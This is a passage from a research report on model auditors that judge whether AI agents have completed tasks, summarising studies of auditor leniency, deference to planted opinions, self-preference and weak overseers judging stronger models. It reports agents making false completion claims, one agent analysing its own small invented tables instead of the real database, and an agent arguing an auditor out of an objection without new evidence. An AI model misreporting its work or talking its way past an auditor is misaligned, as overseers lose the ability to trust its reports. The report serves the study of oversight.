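| GPT-5 | 86% / 22% | 0.64 | 85% / 13% | 0.72 |

With the second step, the auditor rejected a few runs that the benchmark counted as successes, some of them rightly. For example, if an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's program counts a success, but the stricter auditor rejects the run because the agent never compared prices.

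Asking the same auditor several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. A single verdict on a failed website run was correct only about half the time, and a majority of such verdicts is little better than one. Giving the auditor a third possible answer helped more. It caught 36% of the failed website runs when it could answer only success or failure, and 47% when it could also answer "partial success", which counted as a rejection. On desktop tasks the gain was only two percentage points. Completion audits usually ask for a yes or no, so adding a third answer that sends the agent back to work is an easy change to try.

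A lenient auditor also does little to help an agent while it works. On VisualWebArena, the website benchmark, an agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary auditor, and 54% with feedback from the two-step auditor. In a simulated robot task, the ordinary auditor's feedback lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step auditor's feedback raised it to 32%.

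The reason models lean this way is less clear. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach a model to confuse what is true with what pleases people, but they did not test this.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar problem a few months earlier. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents, and 12 auditors judged the same runs. Of the runs that the best auditor, which used GPT-4o, accepted, 69.8% had succeeded, so about three in ten had failed. Of the runs that the benchmarks' own programs accepted, 83.8% had succeeded, but these programs recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o auditor.

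About three in ten of the runs GPT-4o accepted were failures, which may reflect how often the agents failed as well as the auditor's leniency. If the agents had succeeded in half of the runs, GPT-4o would have accepted 36% of the failed ones. If they had succeeded in only 30%, it would have accepted 15% of the failed ones, though 69.8% of accepted runs would have been successes in both cases. A benchmark that ranks auditors only by the share of accepted runs that succeeded can therefore hide a bias towards approval. Andrade and colleagues' ordinary auditor did very well by this measure on AgentRewardBench but still accepted many failures in their own runs.

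Both studies describe older models, and model auditors don't always lean toward approval. WebVoyager's evaluator became much stricter when Rosset and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.2, and the checks that Veritas generated mostly erred by rejecting correct work. Weaker auditors can still be very lenient, as Gemma was in AgentHorizon. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular auditor errs more by approving unfinished work or by rejecting correct work.

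### Deference to an opinion already on record

An auditor often receives someone else's opinion along with the evidence, such as a reviewer's note or the result of a preliminary check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an opinion can override evidence the auditor gathered itself. The four auditors in the study could run code, query databases and inspect files. They judged about 980 finished runs from five sets of tasks, three of them from AJ-Bench.

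Each auditor judged each run three times, and the majority judgment counted as its verdict. Brown and colleagues then repeated this with an added sentence saying, without evidence, that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The expert's supposed opinion was therefore correct only when the auditor's original verdict was wrong. The table's percentages of overturned and corrected verdicts are calculated from the published counts.

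| Auditor | Accuracy without the opinion | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the opinion |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 63% |

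Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate auditor, was also the most likely to abandon a correct verdict when given a false opinion. It did so 40% of the time, averaged equally across the five sets of tasks. The rate varied widely by task. Qwen3-235B abandoned 77% of its correct verdicts on database tasks (36 of 47), but only 12% on SWE-bench Verified, where tests can settle whether a task is complete.

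Brown and colleagues found that an expert's confident judgment overturned 31% of auditors' correct verdicts on average. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run overturned 11%. Both averages count each auditor and set of tasks equally.

#### How auditors talked themselves out of the right answer

In one case, the agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The auditor confirmed that all 200 had arrived and that the other requirements were met, and it accepted the work with a confidence of 0.99. When it was also given an expert's opinion that the work had failed, the auditor made the same checks and noted that the evidence pointed to success, but rejected the work because of the opinion.

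Brown and colleagues had three models compare each reversal with the auditor's earlier run and classify the cause. They attributed 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's to deference, meaning the auditor reached the right conclusion and then gave it up. The two open-weight auditors more often cut their search short or invented support for the new verdict. Three people also classified 97 of the reversals, attributing 73% to deference, 18% to too little investigation and 9% to invention. The classifying models had labelled 26 of those 97 as invention, compared with 9 for the people, so the models probably overstated how often auditors invent support.

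Another case shows how a favourable opinion can lead an auditor to approve unfinished work. The agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without an opinion, the auditor counted the rows in the real tables, noticed the difference, and rated the work 25% complete. When it was told in the added sentence that the agent had met every requirement, the auditor made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and looked only at the small tables. It noticed that they seemed to contain sample data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

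More investigation didn't reliably keep the auditors from changing correct verdicts. The two Claude auditors did so somewhat more often in runs with more turns, while the other two did so less often. Nobody controlled the number of turns, and harder cases may take more of them.

#### Unfavourable opinions had more influence

On four of the five sets of tasks, false unfavourable opinions overturned a larger share of the auditors' correct verdicts than false favourable ones did. A simple bias towards approval would produce the opposite pattern. The table shows these shares for all four auditors combined.

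| Tasks | Good work condemned after an unfavourable opinion | Bad work approved after a favourable opinion |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

This counts against the idea that auditors approve whatever they are shown. But the right-hand column covers only failed runs that the auditor had first rejected. In many of these, the auditor had presumably already rejected the agent's own claim of success, so one more favourable opinion may not add much. The column excludes failed runs that the auditor approved at first, so the numbers don't measure how often these auditors approve unfinished work in an ordinary audit.

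Brown and colleagues suspect that SWE-bench Verified differs partly because its transcripts contain passing tests, which make it hard to persuade an auditor to reject the work. If the tests pass on an unfinished task, the same evidence would wrongly support approving it.

An opinion's influence on the auditor also depends on where it appears and whom it is attributed to. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited failed runs by marking which of the listed kinds of error had occurred, and an added statement claimed that all of them had. The auditor marked 77% of the kinds it had previously left blank when the statement was in its instructions, and 43% when it was in a message within the transcript. In another comparison, the figure was 80% when the statement was attributed to an expert and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier model auditor. An agent's completion claim also appears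 in the transcript, so it may carry less weight than a reviewer's note. However, these statements alleged errors, and a claim of success might have a different effect.

#### Answering the auditor back

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, an undated blog experiment from Strange Loop Canon, is closer to what happens in a loop, where the agent can respond to an objection. One model defended decisions on purchasing, access rights and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. Each of the 150 cases had some evidence in its favour, but not enough to satisfy the rules. The auditor gave a first verdict, the other model usually responded, and the auditor then made its final decision.

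In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then approved, although the agent's response contained no new evidence. In one of these cases, a model had met its overall performance target but did badly for small businesses, and the auditor objected. The agent replied that full disclosure and later testing would deal with the problem, and the auditor turned its objection into a caveat. The auditor approved none of the 25 cases in which the agent had no chance to respond.

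The cases were deliberately borderline, the post doesn't name the models, and no other researchers have reviewed the work. Still, the failure could plausibly occur in a completion audit, where an agent that can't make a test pass might argue that the test doesn't matter. Claude Code limits such exchanges by ending the loop when the agent keeps answering without using a tool, but an agent could run an irrelevant command and then make the same argument.

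#### What a warning costs

The simplest remedy is a warning. Brown and colleagues added one line to the auditor's instructions, telling it that earlier opinions might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, the false opinion overturned 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But a true opinion also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%.

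The value of this depends on how often the opinions are right. Suppose an auditor gives 1,000 verdicts, 750 of them correct, and an opinion then contradicts each one.

| | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct in the end |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Without the warning | 135 | 75 | 690 |
| With the warning | 38 | 30 | 742 |

In this case the warning helps. If the opinions came from a careful reviewer who objected only when the auditor was wrong, the warning would have no correct verdicts to protect and would prevent 45 corrections. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the 18% is well above the 11% that Brown and colleagues' main counts give for the same auditor. They also wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of influence it had to counter.

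Other remedies were less effective. Making the auditor cite evidence for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%, while useful corrections fell from 30% to 19%. The Strange Loop Canon experiment also tested a reminder to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations in place of evidence. With the reminder, the auditor gave way in 4% of cases instead of 12%.

A developer could hide earlier opinions from the auditor, but that would also lose the cases in which an opinion leads to a better check, which make up about a third of the useful corrections. In one, an agent had claimed that a director's list of favourite films included a certain title, and the page with the list was blocked. Without an opinion, the auditor assumed the claim was plausible. After reading an opinion that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, and the film wasn't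 on it. To keep this benefit, a developer could have the auditor give a verdict before seeing the opinion, then let it change that verdict only if it can point to new evidence or a specific mistake in its first judgment. Neither experiment tested that rule.

### Blind spots shared by auditor and agent

An auditor that runs on the agent's own model may misinterpret an instruction in the same way the agent did, or lack the same knowledge. It may also favour work that resembles its own. Earlier studies found this self-preference in models that grade text, but the evidence for agents is mostly indirect.

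Some of it comes from an unplanned overlap in Brown and colleagues' design, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both one of the auditors and the agent that produced the runs for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Other agents produced the remaining runs. The table gives the auditors' accuracy.

| Tasks | Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
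| Databases | Various | 70% | 74% | 57% | 55% |
| Files | Various | 75% | 83% | 59% | 67% |
| Web research | Various | 71% | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 63% | 76% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 79% | 78% | 71% |

On Terminal-Bench, the two Claude auditors did worse than the two from other developers, although they did better on all the tasks from other agents. Shared blind spots could produce this pattern. But the Claude auditors did no worse than the others on SWE-bench Verified, which has more than four times as many runs. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so the additional errors on Terminal-Bench could be either.

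Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also unusually unlikely to change its verdicts on its own model's work. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, the opposing opinion overturned only 5% of its correct verdicts on that work and corrected only 6% of its wrong ones (8 of 144), compared with 21% and 71% on other agents' work. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 37% of its correct verdicts and 58% of its wrong ones when it judged the same runs. Brown and colleagues say Sonnet's lower rate of harmful reversals on its own model's work is consistent with self-preference. Sonnet could also be more certain about work it would have done the same way, whether or not it approves of that work. The published counts for these benchmarks combine favourable and unfavourable opinions, so they can't separate the two explanations.

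Other results are evidence against self-preference. In RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra as a fresh auditor caught a larger share of the false claims from an agent running on GPT-6 Astra than from one running on Claude Opus 5.5. In the small pilot with two Claude models, Claude Haiku 4.5 found unsupported additions about equally often in its own answers and in a Llama model's. Neither comparison is conclusive, because one agent's mistakes may be easier to see than another's.

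A better test would have agents from two model families attempt the same tasks, and auditors from both families judge all the runs. Suppose auditor A accepts 30% of the false claims from its own family's agent and 20% of those from the other agent. If auditor B accepts the same percentage from each agent as A does, the first agent is more convincing. If B instead accepts 20% from A's family's agent and 30% from its own, each auditor is more lenient with its own family.

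Choosing an auditor from a different model family is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't remove the general tendency to approve. When Andrade and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 models judge agents built on other companies' models, the judges still accepted between 36% and 49% of the failed runs.

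## How the auditor's capability limits what its verdict is worth

Even an auditor that isn't biased towards approval may be unable to tell finished work from unfinished work. The evidence may be the same in both cases, so that no model could tell them apart, or it may differ in ways that this auditor can't recognise.

### The evidence sets a ceiling

Suppose two agents attempt the date task in different projects. Each runs only its new test, which passes, and then stops. The older tests still pass in one project, but two of them now fail in the other. The transcripts are the same, so an auditor that reads only the transcript is equally likely to accept either attempt. If every attempt ended this way, the auditor's two acceptance rates would be equal and its discrimination would be 0, whichever model it ran on.

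In most sets of tasks the evidence overlaps only in part. The table gives invented figures for the date task.

| What the transcript shows | Out of 100 finished attempts | Out of 100 unfinished attempts |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The full suite passing | 60 | 10 |
| Only the new test passing | 40 | 60 |
| A failing test | 0 | 30 |

In the 10 unfinished attempts in the top row, the converter gets two-digit years wrong and no test covers them.

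An auditor does best here by accepting only the attempts in the top row. It then accepts 60% of the finished attempts and 10% of the unfinished ones, a discrimination of 0.50. If it also accepted the middle row, the rates would be 100% and 70%, and its discrimination would fall to 0.30. No rule for reading these transcripts can do better than 0.50. This limit is the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence for finished and unfinished attempts. It equals the sum of the differences in frequency for every kind of evidence that is more common among finished attempts.

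The reason is short. If a(x) is the probability that the auditor accepts when it sees evidence x, then

discrimination = sum over all x of a(x) × [P(x if finished) − P(x if unfinished)]

Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when a(x) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the total variation distance.

An auditor can raise the ceiling by gathering more evidence. If it runs the full suite itself, it sees the suite pass in all 100 finished attempts and in only 10 of the unfinished ones, which raises the ceiling to 0.90. Leaving out evidence can never raise the ceiling and often lowers it.

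Nobody knows exactly how high discrimination can go on a real set of tasks, but the best auditor's score so far gives a rough lower bound. In AgentHorizon, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a discrimination of 0.55 on whole recordings in a single call, while Gemma 4 31B reached 0.20 on the same recordings. The recordings held enough evidence to reach 0.55, so most of Gemma's shortfall must come from its limited ability to interpret that evidence.

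### An auditor that checks what it can and guesses the rest

Psychophysics, the study of how well people detect things like faint sounds, has a simple model of someone who sometimes perceives a signal and otherwise guesses. Applied to an auditor, it needs two numbers. The auditor can really check a share c of the tasks, and its verdict on those is always right. It can't tell whether the others are finished, and accepts them with probability s. This gives

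true acceptance rate = c + (1 − c)s

false acceptance rate = (1 − c)s

discrimination = c

The guesses add the same amount to both acceptance rates, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels them out. The share c can be far below the evidence ceiling but cannot exceed it.

The table applies the model to 1,000 completion claims, 700 of them true. The top row uses the rates of 94% and 54% from the earlier example. These rates follow from setting c to 0.4 and s to 0.9, and no experiment measured exactly these values.

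| Auditor | c | s | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Accepted claims that are true | Finished tasks sent back |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Weak, trusting prompt | 0.4 | 0.9 | 94% | 54% | 658 of 820 (80%) | 42 |
| Weak, sceptical prompt | 0.4 | 0.2 | 52% | 12% | 364 of 400 (91%) | 336 |
| Strong, trusting prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% | 9% | 693 of 720 (96%) | 7 |
| Strong, sceptical prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 92% | 2% | 644 of 650 (99%) | 56 |

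A developer worried about false acceptances may tell the weak auditor to be sceptical. This raises the share of accepted claims that are true from 80% to 91%, but the auditor then sends back nearly half of the finished work. The strong auditor does better on both measures without a change of prompt. In this model, the auditor's capability and the evidence determine how many claims it can't check (600 for the weak auditor and 100 for the strong one), and the prompt determines what happens to those claims.

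The sceptical prompt stops 126 more false claims than the trusting one but also sends back 294 more finished tasks. It is therefore worth using only if a false acceptance does more than 2.33 times as much harm as a false rejection. This ratio equals the odds that a claim is true before the audit, because an auditor that is guessing has no other information about the claim. A rejection based on a guess also gives the agent no real fault to repair.

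The model is only an illustration. Real auditors have degrees of confidence, and they can misread evidence and be sure of the wrong answer. They may also find failure easier to confirm than success, because a single failing test can show that a task is unfinished, but no single passing test can show that it is finished. A good prompt can also do more than shift the auditor's guesses. When Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe a good attempt before judging the run, its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64. When the illustrative model is fitted to their rates, c rises by the same amount and s falls from 0.88 to 0.67, so the extra step apparently helped the auditor check more and made it less likely to accept claims it couldn't check.

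An auditor that can detect when it is guessing could also flag those guesses. *Judging the Judges* (2024) let human graders who lacked the knowledge to judge an answer mark it "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for someone to review. An auditor with this option would pass the 600 claims it can't check to a person or a stronger model instead of mixing its guesses with its real findings. However, weak auditors may not be able to identify those claims.

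### Stronger agents' failures are harder to reject

How much an auditor can check also depends on which agent's work it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) kept the auditors fixed and varied the agent. The agents were 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model work through a command line. They differed mostly in the model they ran on and solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the study's 250 issues.

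For each attempt, the auditor received the code repository's name, the issue description and the agent's patch, meaning its changes to the code. It received no transcript and could not run anything. It then judged whether the patch resolved the issue, and Li compared this verdict with the recorded test result. The plan was to use four auditors, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through, so the main results come from the other three and cover 8,743 attempts.

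| Auditor | Passing patches accepted (median agent) | Failing patches accepted (median agent) | Failing patches accepted (lowest and highest agent) |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.8% | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

Based on these medians, discrimination was about 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol. A single error rate would be misleading because the rate varied widely between agents, as the last column shows. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 7.5% of one agent's failed patches and 95.0% of another's.

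Some of that spread could be because agents fail on different issues. A strong agent fails mainly on hard issues, where any wrong patch may be difficult to recognise. Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches only with other agents' failed patches for the same issue, then averaged the differences over all issues.

The auditors still accepted a larger share of failed patches from agents that solved more issues. Averaged over the three auditors, the rank correlation between issues solved and false acceptance rate was +0.819, where +1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half. The auditors also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but false acceptance rose faster. Their discrimination between correct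 and failed patches was therefore lower for stronger agents, with a mean rank correlation of −0.747.

One simple reason could be that weak agents sometimes submit an empty patch, which any auditor can reject. Removing the 271 empty patches weakened the correlations only a little, to +0.777 and −0.694. A more general reason could be that a capable agent fixes the obvious mistakes, so its remaining failures look like working code. In the date task, a weak agent might submit a function that crashes on the user's own example, while a strong agent's function handles that example but fails on the last day of February. Li did not test this explanation.

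Auditors accepted fewer failed patches for issues that many other agents solved. The estimated false acceptance rate was 38 to 48 points lower for issues that all the other agents solved than for issues that none of them solved. Li had expected the opposite, on the theory that convincing failures are near misses. An issue that is easy to solve may also be easy to judge. But the pattern was reversed in Li's analysis of the web tasks in AgentRewardBench, so neither pattern holds in general.

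#### The follow-up with OpenHands

Li then repeated the test on eight public submissions built on OpenHands, using the same three auditors, prompt and 250 issues. Here the association was even stronger. The mean rank correlation with the agent's success rate was +0.944 for false acceptance and −0.937 for discrimination. The four better configurations had false acceptance rates 18 to 28 points above those of the other four.

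With only eight configurations, Li could check all 40,320 ways of assigning the success rates to them. Four assignments gave a correlation with false acceptance at least as strong as the observed one, and 16 did so for discrimination. Leaving out any one configuration made little difference. Li wrote the plan for the follow-up after seeing the first results but before reading any of the new verdicts.

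The idea came from AgentRewardBench, where all 15 available evaluators accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of four agents, more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks. All 15 accepted the weakest agent's failures less often. Four agents are too few to rule out chance, so Li then tested 35 agents.

#### Showing the auditor the agent's own report

The auditors in the main study never saw the agent's final message, so its wording can't explain why they approved so many failures. Li separately tested whether seeing the message would make their verdicts worse, using 21 of the agents and 100 issues. Each auditor judged each patch three times, in random order: once with no message, once with the agent's own final message, and once with a final message the same agent had written about a different issue.

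The agent's own message had no clear effect on how often the auditor accepted failed patches. The acceptance rate changed by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out average increases of more than about 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The unrelated message had no clear effect either.

This seems to conflict with Advani's small experiment, in which rewriting the closing message changed 24% of verdicts, but the two tests differed. Advani replaced honest admissions of failure with false claims, so the auditors lost accurate information as well as receiving misleading information. They were also judging customer-service conversations, where the closing message may be the plainest statement of the result, whereas Li's auditors always had the code. The new test is larger and randomised, and its results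 make a large average effect unlikely when the auditor reads a patch. It doesn't show whether the same is true when an auditor reads a whole transcript full of the agent's explanations.

#### How much weight the result can bear

Li is the study's only author and keeps the code and the individual verdicts private, so others can't easily check the study. GPT-6 Sol, one of the three auditors, also helped substantially with the design, the analysis and the writing. The comparison between agents is observational. Stronger agents tend to run on newer models, often with larger budgets, and any of these differences might affect how convincing their patches look. The follow-up used new agents but the same issues, and the auditors may have seen those issues and their solutions in training.

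Many tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If strong agents fail mainly when a test rejects a correct patch, an auditor that accepts such a patch is right, and the apparent rise in false acceptance is partly due to faulty tests. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches, showing it the maintainers' solution and the tests but not the test results or the auditors' verdicts. Of 175 failed patches that most auditors had accepted, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 41 (23%). However, it disputed these results about equally often for strong and weak agents, and adjusting for its answers left the association between false acceptance and capability almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 could make the same mistakes as the auditors, and no human has reviewed the patches yet.

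The study also can't separate the limit set by the auditor's capability from the limit set by the evidence. A patch contains no test output, so even the best possible auditor might not judge it reliably, and its judgments might get worse as agents' failures come to look more like successes. If so, a better auditor would have to run the code to improve much. GPT-6 Sol discriminated better than the other two auditors, so they were below the limit set by the evidence, but the study doesn't show how far below it GPT-6 Sol was.

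#### A strong auditor with a stricter standard

In another part of the study, four auditors judged 1,240 customer-service conversations handled by agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Discrimination, calculated from Li's error rates, was 0.47 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.24 for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 0.14 for GPT-6 Sol, which had done best on the patches. GPT-6 Sol accepted 7% of the failed conversations but only 21% of the successful ones.

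One cause was a rule in the company policy that forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke it in every conversation. The reference outcome depends only on the final database, but the auditors' prompt defined success to include following the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, and under the policy it may well have been right. A capable auditor can notice more violations and still give a less useful verdict if the person relying on it only wants to know whether the refund went through.

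### Earlier experiments with weak overseers

Before completion audits became common, researchers studied weak judges of strong models because they expected that people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue for answers to questions from nine datasets, and used that model and three weaker ones as judges. They found that more capable models were generally better judges.

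In one arrangement, the arguing model picked the answer it thought correct, then tried to convince a judge that could ask it questions. This is similar to an agent defending its claim that a task is complete. The judges were about equally convinced whether the model had picked the right answer or a wrong one. When a second model argued for the other answer, the judges identified far more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did not benefit from these debates.

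Some of the questions were about an article that only the arguing models could read. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article itself. This is a reason to show the auditor the finished work rather than have it question the agent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to a similar finding from experiments with human judges, who often went wrong because the model advising them had obscured the relevant evidence.

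In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to describe how oversight changes with capability. They set models against each other in four games in which one side tries to escape detection or mislead the other. They assumed that an overseer's skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play at all, then rises with its general capability, and levels off once it plays as well as the game allows. They measured capability in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven.

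"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that an overseer 400 Elo points below the system it oversees would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the oversight game, and less often with still stronger systems. The highest figure is for judging a debate, where a coin toss would succeed half the time. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. The games involve opponents that are trying to win, so the percentages don't carry over to agents that are honestly mistaken about their work.

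In three of the four games, the overseer gained more from added capability than its opponent did, so a gap of the same size would matter less among stronger models. The exception was a game in which a model hides a fault in a program and the overseer looks for it. More capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it. Li found that ordinary failed patches did become more convincing as agents improved. The planted faults were simple and often obvious to people, which may explain why capability didn't help to conceal them.

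### Evidence can stand in for skill

An auditor that cannot do a task itself may also be unable to judge whether an agent has done it. *JudgeBench* (2024) is a benchmark based on the idea that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on 200 questions, 160 of them about business and finance. Experts wrote or corrected the reference answers and graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then graded the same answers, with and without the reference answers. The researchers also knew whether each grading model had answered each question correctly itself. The table shows how well the models' grades agreed with the experts' grades, measured by Cohen's kappa.

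| Grading model | Questions it got right: no reference | With reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With reference |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

When the models graded answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, their grades agreed with the experts' barely more than chance would predict. Giving them a correct reference answer removed most of this weakness, and the small Qwen model could grade better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. Letting a model write its own reference did not help on these questions (GPT-4o's kappa was 0.13), and a subtly wrong reference led models to reject correct answers. Of 40 references that GPT-4 had written for an existing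 benchmark, 15 contained a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

All of these models are now old, and today's would presumably get more of the questions right. But agents now do harder work too, and the point about evidence still fits newer results. In AJ-Bench, for example, auditors did better when they had access to the finished work.

### When checking takes less skill than doing

An auditor can sometimes check work that it couldn't do itself. Checking a sudoku for repeated digits is easier than solving it. An agent may need hours and considerable skill to repair a failing program, but once it has run the tests, a very small model can read that the exit code is 0. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of oversight by weaker models, notes that many researchers have improved a strong model with feedback from small, specialised verifiers. For objectives like these, a weak auditor's c can be close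 to 1 however strong the agent becomes.

This supports Anthropic's advice to write conditions that the agent's own output can prove. The user who writes the condition and the program that prints the result then handle much of the difficulty, leaving little for the auditor to do.

Still, besides reading the number, the auditor must check which tests the command ran and whether the agent edited the code afterwards. In a long transcript, the last edit may be hundreds of messages away from the test output.

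Some objectives are about as hard to check as to achieve. If the task is to find every security flaw in a program, an auditor can confirm each reported flaw fairly easily, but it would have to search the program again to confirm that none is missing. The same applies to a literature review that claims to cover all relevant studies. To check a patch, the auditor has to predict how the code behaves on untested inputs, unless it can run the code on them.

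Gathering evidence also takes skill, which may be why tools helped some auditors in AgentHorizon and hurt others. A small auditor is therefore a better fit when the software collects the decisive evidence for it.

A more capable model does not solve every problem with auditing. The Universal Verifier became more accurate on a newer model, but the most accurate auditor that Brown and colleagues tested was also the quickest to give up a correct verdict when an expert supposedly disagreed.

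### Keeping a small auditor or using the agent's own model

By default, Claude Code pairs the agent with a small, fast auditor. Li's results suggest that if a team upgrades the agent but not the auditor, the audit will catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. The table gives an invented example with a gap in false acceptance about as large as the one Li found between stronger and weaker agents.

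| Out of 1,000 claims | Older agent | Newer agent |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| True claims | 400 | 750 |
| True acceptance rate | 85% | 91% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 72% |
| False claims stopped | 300 | 70 |
| Finished tasks sent back | 60 | 68 |
| Accepted claims that are true | 53% | 79% |

Accepted claims are more trustworthy with the newer agent because more of its claims are true before the audit. The audit now raises the share of true claims by only four percentage points, from 75% to 79%, and sends back almost as many finished tasks as unfinished ones. If the newer agent might damage finished work when told to continue, the team could be better off without the audit. The team wouldn't notice this from the share of accepted claims that turn out to be true, because that share has gone up, or from error rates measured on the older agent's work.

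Using the agent's own model as the auditor, as in the OpenHands example, avoids this growing gap because every upgrade applies to both. It worked well in RUIBench when GPT-6 Astra audited its own claims. But the auditor may share the agent's mistakes. The models that Krumdick and colleagues tested wrongly accepted more of their own answers than of other models', though the difference was smaller when the models were given an expert's reference answer. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to judge its own wrong answer correct, so the difference need not come from favouritism.

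Li found only mixed evidence in AgentRewardBench that auditors favor agents from their own model family. An auditor running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while one running on Llama accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of 14 such comparisons showed a clear difference in either direction.

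The small auditor is probably good enough for objectives that a test result can settle, and it saves money. When the verdict takes judgment, an auditor about as capable as the agent is safer, preferably one from another developer. It costs more, but it doesn't have to judge every round. A loop could use the small auditor until it accepts a claim, then have the strong one judge that claim before the loop ends. If the strong auditor doesn't see the small one's verdict, the pair can't accept more unfinished work than the strong auditor would alone, but a finished task now has to pass both. None of these experiments tested such a pair.

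## Whether a verdict should name the model that gave it

A team may use a small model to audit most rounds and a strong one to audit the last. If the software records only "accepted", nobody can later tell which model accepted a given claim.

Neither the verdict that OpenHands documents nor the result of the whole loop names the auditing model. The developer chooses that model when starting the loop, so the developer's own program could log its name. Someone who receives only the result won't see the name.

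According to Anthropic's documentation, typing `/goal` during a Claude Code session shows the condition, the time and tokens spent, the number of turns evaluated and the auditor's latest reason. The documentation doesn't list the auditor's name as part of this display. The same small model also names sessions, so a user who changes it to get cheaper session titles also changes the auditor, and a verdict of "met" looks the same from either model.

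DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, published a fuller record for a mobile robot that fetches and carries objects. The *Agent Prompt Record* for the "goal completion critic" lists the model (o4-mini), its reasoning effort (low), its tools (none) and the full prompt. A matching record for the agent lists o3, also at low effort, with four tools. Readers of both can see that a smaller model judges a larger one.

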